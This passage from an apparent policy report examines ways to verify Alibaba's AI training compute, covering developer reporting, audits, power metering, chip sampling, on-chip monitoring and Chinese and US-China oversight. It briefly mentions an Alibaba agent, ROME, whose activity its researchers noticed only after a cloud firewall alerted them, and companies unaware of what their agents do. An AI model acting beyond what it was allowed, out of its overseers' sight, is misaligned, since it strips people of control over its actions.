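The United States once placed a similar duty on developers, with a threshold ten times as high. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, required companies under US jurisdiction to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. California has since used the same threshold in a state law.

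Developer reporting also works badly for accidents the developer hasn't noticed. In November 2026 Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports from AI companies but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Alibaba's researchers were similarly unaware of what ROME was doing until the cloud's firewall alerted them. The EU duty to report serious incidents might not have covered ROME, since it applies only to models with systemic risk and ROME's additional pre-training was far too small to reach the threshold.

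### Separation inside Alibaba

Banks and accounting firms use internal barriers to stop one department from influencing another's judgement. Alibaba could similarly give a separate compliance office the power to inspect and halt Qwen's training runs. The office would check the records of the cloud business.

To be independent, it would need its own copy of the scheduling and billing records, updated automatically so that nobody in the cloud or the laboratories could alter them first. The scheduler would need its approval before releasing thousands of chips. Its head would also need protection from dismissal by Wu, because Wu wants the next Qwen model to be on time.

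Alibaba's board could provide some of that protection. According to Alibaba Group, six of the board's ten members are independent directors. They could appoint the head of the office and receive its reports directly. But the Alibaba Partnership, a body of mainly senior managers, has special rights to nominate directors. Independent directors also have a duty to act in the company's interests, and they may see a delayed flagship model as a bigger threat to those interests than an unreported training run.

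The segments Alibaba created in 2026 don't provide this kind of independence, because the cloud and the laboratories still report to the same chief executive and board. Separate accounts would help with oversight only if Alibaba also published how many chip-hours the cloud supplied to the laboratories.

Alibaba's *Model Governance* describes internal safety work from algorithm design through training and safety evaluation to the content a model generates. Careful work of this kind can prevent accidents, but Alibaba does it on its own products and is also the source of the description.

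#### What T-Head's listing could add

T-Head's planned listing in Hong Kong is more promising, though only as a source of spending figures. Hong Kong's rules require a listed company to disclose large, regular sales to its controlling shareholder, set yearly limits on them, and have its auditors and independent directors review them. If Alibaba kept control of T-Head, the public would probably learn how much Alibaba spent on T-Head's chips each year.

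With a rough price per chip, analysts could estimate how many chips Alibaba had bought. This estimate would be better evidence than remarks on an earnings call, but it would give only an upper limit on the T-Head chips available for Qwen and would leave out the Nvidia hardware.

#### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could check Alibaba's use of its chips much as a financial auditor checks cash. The auditor would start with a list of every chip and calculate the total hours available. The hours spent on training, inference, other tasks and idle time must add up to that total.

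Suppose Alibaba hid half of a Qwen run's 12 million chip-hours by assigning them to another project, such as an advertising model. An auditor could pick a sample of those hours and ask for the original request, the job's logs, its power readings and the finished product. Faking all of these consistently would take many employees, any of whom might reveal the deception.

The method fails if the list of chips is incomplete, because Alibaba would not have to account for the hours used on an unlisted cluster. The auditor would also depend on Alibaba for access and probably for its fee. A law could let a regulator choose the auditor and could make the auditor liable for negligence, as financial law often does.

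Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent for foreign access. For years China stopped American inspectors from examining the work of accounting firms that audited Chinese companies. Congress responded with a law that would remove those companies from US stock exchanges, and in July 2022 US regulators added Alibaba to the list of companies at risk. The two countries reached an agreement in August. American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December their agency announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

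China conceded because its companies had a great deal to lose, and because both sides could limit the inspection to audit papers. Records of how Qwen was trained are more sensitive, because they would reveal Alibaba's methods to the government of its main competitors and could show which American chips it had used. The precedent makes foreign inspection conceivable, but China would need a similarly strong incentive to agree.

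### Measuring data centres from outside

An outside measurement would be valuable because it wouldn't depend on what Alibaba chose to report. Researchers have proposed several kinds, and some are already in use.

#### Registers of large clusters

A register would list each large cluster, its owner, its location and its approximate computing power. Biden's order included one, and required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 10,000, the size assumed for the Qwen4-Max estimate, has a tenth of that speed, so a register meant to catch such runs would need a much lower reporting threshold.

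Independent researchers can build a partial register without a law. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 500 systems, which they estimated covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Analysts also use satellite images and planning documents to find large sites, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment.

Satellite imagery works today for the biggest campuses, but it shows little of what is inside them. Alibaba could put a training cluster in a building full of ordinary cloud servers, and the roof and fans would look the same from above. It could also split its capacity among many smaller buildings, although that would make training one large model slower.

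#### Power use

Electricity meters are reliable, and a utility keeps its own readings, which Alibaba can't simply edit. A large pre-training run is also recognisable because it draws nearly constant power for weeks, with short dips when the run saves its progress or chips wait for one another, while a service such as the Qwen app tends to be busier by day than at night.

The 14 megawatts estimated for the Qwen4-Max run would stand out on a meter for a single hall, but not on one for a campus of several hundred megawatts. Alibaba could also hide the run's power pattern by running other jobs on spare chips. Metering is mature, but working out from a meter what the computers are doing is still a research problem.

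In China, the state-owned grid companies have most of the relevant electricity readings, which could give Chinese officials evidence that Alibaba doesn't control. Foreign governments would have to rely on rough estimates from satellite images.

#### Counting chips

Inspectors with access to a data centre could check serial numbers against a list from the manufacturer. They wouldn't need to look at every chip. Suppose a hidden run used 10,000 of the 560,000 Zhenwu chips that T-Head had shipped by May 2026, or about 1.8% of them. If inspectors examined *n* chips at random, the chance of missing every chip involved would be:

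(1 − 0.018)ⁿ

With about 170 chips, that chance falls to 5%, and a small team could examine that many even if they were spread over dozens of sites.

The calculation works only if the list is complete and an inspector can tell from a chip what it has been doing. Neither is true of Zhenwu at present. T-Head, which has the shipping records, belongs to Alibaba, so inspectors would want to compare those records with the chip factory's, but Alibaba hasn't named the factory. Counting chips is easy once inspectors have access and a trustworthy list, but no foreign government has either for Alibaba's data centres in China.

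#### Measurement on or beside the chip

A chip could record its own work. In one design, its built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer gives inspectors a full account of its training runs. The inspectors choose a short stretch of a run, repeat it on a computer they trust, and check whether the fingerprints match. If Alibaba had left out a run, some chips would hold fingerprints that didn't match any run it reported.

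In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) assessed this and other methods and concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They warned that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

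Companies' existing products are more modest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could help show which country a chip is in. It was optional for customers, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is training. Even this kind of feature can cause political trouble. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed tracking exported chips.

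A recorder inside the Zhenwu chip would have a flaw, because T-Head would design it. Outside experts could examine the design and test samples, but they would also need assurance that the chips in Alibaba's data centres matched the samples. Separate devices on the network cables between servers may suit an in-house developer better. Another organisation could build and seal them, and they would measure the traffic between machines without relying on T-Head's software. They would have to keep up with connections of 400 gigabits per second or more and keep Alibaba's trade secrets confidential.

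Methods that rely on people need no new chips, and governments could use them now. An engineer who worked on Qwen would know whether Alibaba had trained a model that it didn't report. But in China, the engineer would take a serious risk by talking to a foreign government, and would have to trust Chinese officials before talking to them instead.

### Supervision by the Chinese state

Only the Chinese government can send an inspector into Alibaba's data centres immediately. It can already obtain the company's records, and could compare them with power readings from the grid. China has no published rule that requires developers to report a training run because of its size, but regulators could add one to the existing rules on generative AI without waiting for new technology.

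Chinese regulators have shown some interest in models that companies haven't released. In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. An expert panel had earlier proposed requiring only registration for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. It also proposed that companies keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only in China.

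A system like this would require officials to know which advanced models exist before the public does, which would fill a large gap in the current rules. But the aim of the talks was to keep valuable technology in China, so a security review might focus more on who could obtain a model than on whether it was safe. The talks could also lead to nothing, since officials were still discussing the scope and hadn't set a date.

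The same restrictions could make it harder for other governments to learn about Qwen. The Decoder reported that officials discussed placing the transfer of protected AI technology under China's national security law. If they did, Alibaba might hesitate to give the European Commission details of a new model's design and training, even where EU law required them.

Alibaba would find it hard to deceive a determined Chinese regulator. Beijing has acted against the company before, notably when it stopped the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020. But officials may not want to stop a Qwen run, because China's government wants its companies to catch up with American ones and Qwen is one of the country's most successful models. A regulator may therefore press Wu harder to finish a risky run than to halt it.

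#### Exchanging information between governments

Other countries would benefit from Chinese supervision only if China told them about it. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

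In a case like ROME, if the agent had attacked a computer in another country, an incident channel could have helped the two governments quickly establish where the attack came from and that nobody had ordered it. The channel wouldn't help much with a large training run that went as planned, since there would be no incident to report.

The dialogue could later cover training. Each government might tell the other how many training runs above an agreed size its companies had carried out, without naming the companies or describing the models. Even this would be awkward for the United States, which no longer has a general federal requirement to report training runs. It would be asking China for information about Alibaba that it doesn't routinely collect about American developers such as Google.

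Neither side would have much reason to believe the other's numbers if it couldn't check them. Chinese officials could understate how much training Alibaba does, or pass on an understated figure in good faith. The 2022 inspections of audit firms are a better model than a simple exchange of documents, because American inspectors saw original papers and chose which ones to examine.

### The alternatives compared

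| Substitute | Who would check | Evidence | How Alibaba could get round it | Could it apply to Alibaba in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by the developer | European Commission | Alibaba's compute estimate and documents; tests of the model | Understate the tokens, or keep the model out of Europe | Yes, for models it offers in the EU, but without inspections in China |
| Separation and audit | A compliance office and outside auditors | Scheduling and billing records, matched to a list of chips | Leave chips off the list, or put pressure on the office | Yes, if Alibaba or Chinese law required it; foreign auditors would need China's consent |
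| Measurement of data centres | Inspectors, utilities or researchers | Satellite images, power readings, chip counts, monitoring devices | Mix training with other work, or split it among sites | Only roughly from abroad; properly with China's consent |
| Chinese supervision and exchange | Chinese regulators, then foreign governments | Potentially all of Alibaba's records, plus grid data | Persuade officials that Qwen's progress matters more | Yes, but other countries would see only what China shared |

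### Whether to regulate the developer or the host

The case for making the developer the main point of control is strong. Alibaba's laboratories decide how large a model to build, what to train it on and whether to release it. A duty on them would apply equally to training runs in Hangzhou, in a rented hall in Malaysia, or divided between the two. A company also couldn't escape it by buying its own computers. The EU already regulates developers this way, so other governments could copy a working law.

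The host still matters when the duty falls on the developer, because the developer might fail to report. A small or secretive developer might never come to a regulator's attention, but a cloud company that rents it 10,000 chips is much more likely to notice it. Egan and Heim also argued that AI companies' cybersecurity promises would have to cover computing providers as well as developers, because a thief can steal a model's weights from the machines that store them.

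The two approaches could work fairly well together. Every developer above a threshold would report its runs, and every host would keep records of large jobs. A regulator could compare the two accounts if the host and developer were separate companies. If one company did both, the law could require an additional check, such as an auditor chosen by the regulator or sealed monitoring devices. This rule would apply to Google as well as Alibaba, which might make it easier for China to accept.

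A sceptic could object that all of this still relies on Alibaba's own records. Alibaba supplies the number that the Commission receives, a compliance office reads Alibaba's logs, and a Chinese inspector will usually begin by asking Alibaba for a file. Adding more readers won't help if the company is willing to falsify the original records.

The objection holds for reporting and internal separation, but not for evidence that comes from outside Alibaba, such as a grid company's meter, a factory's delivery records or a test of the finished model. None of these is conclusive alone. Suppose Alibaba reported only 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that really used 1.7 × 10²⁵ and about 17 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The reported run would account for roughly 8 gigawatt-hours, so a regulator with the hall's power readings could ask what the other 9 were for. Alibaba might answer that the chips had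 been serving the Qwen app. An outsider would have to inspect the machines on site to check that answer, and at present only the Chinese government can order Alibaba to let them in.
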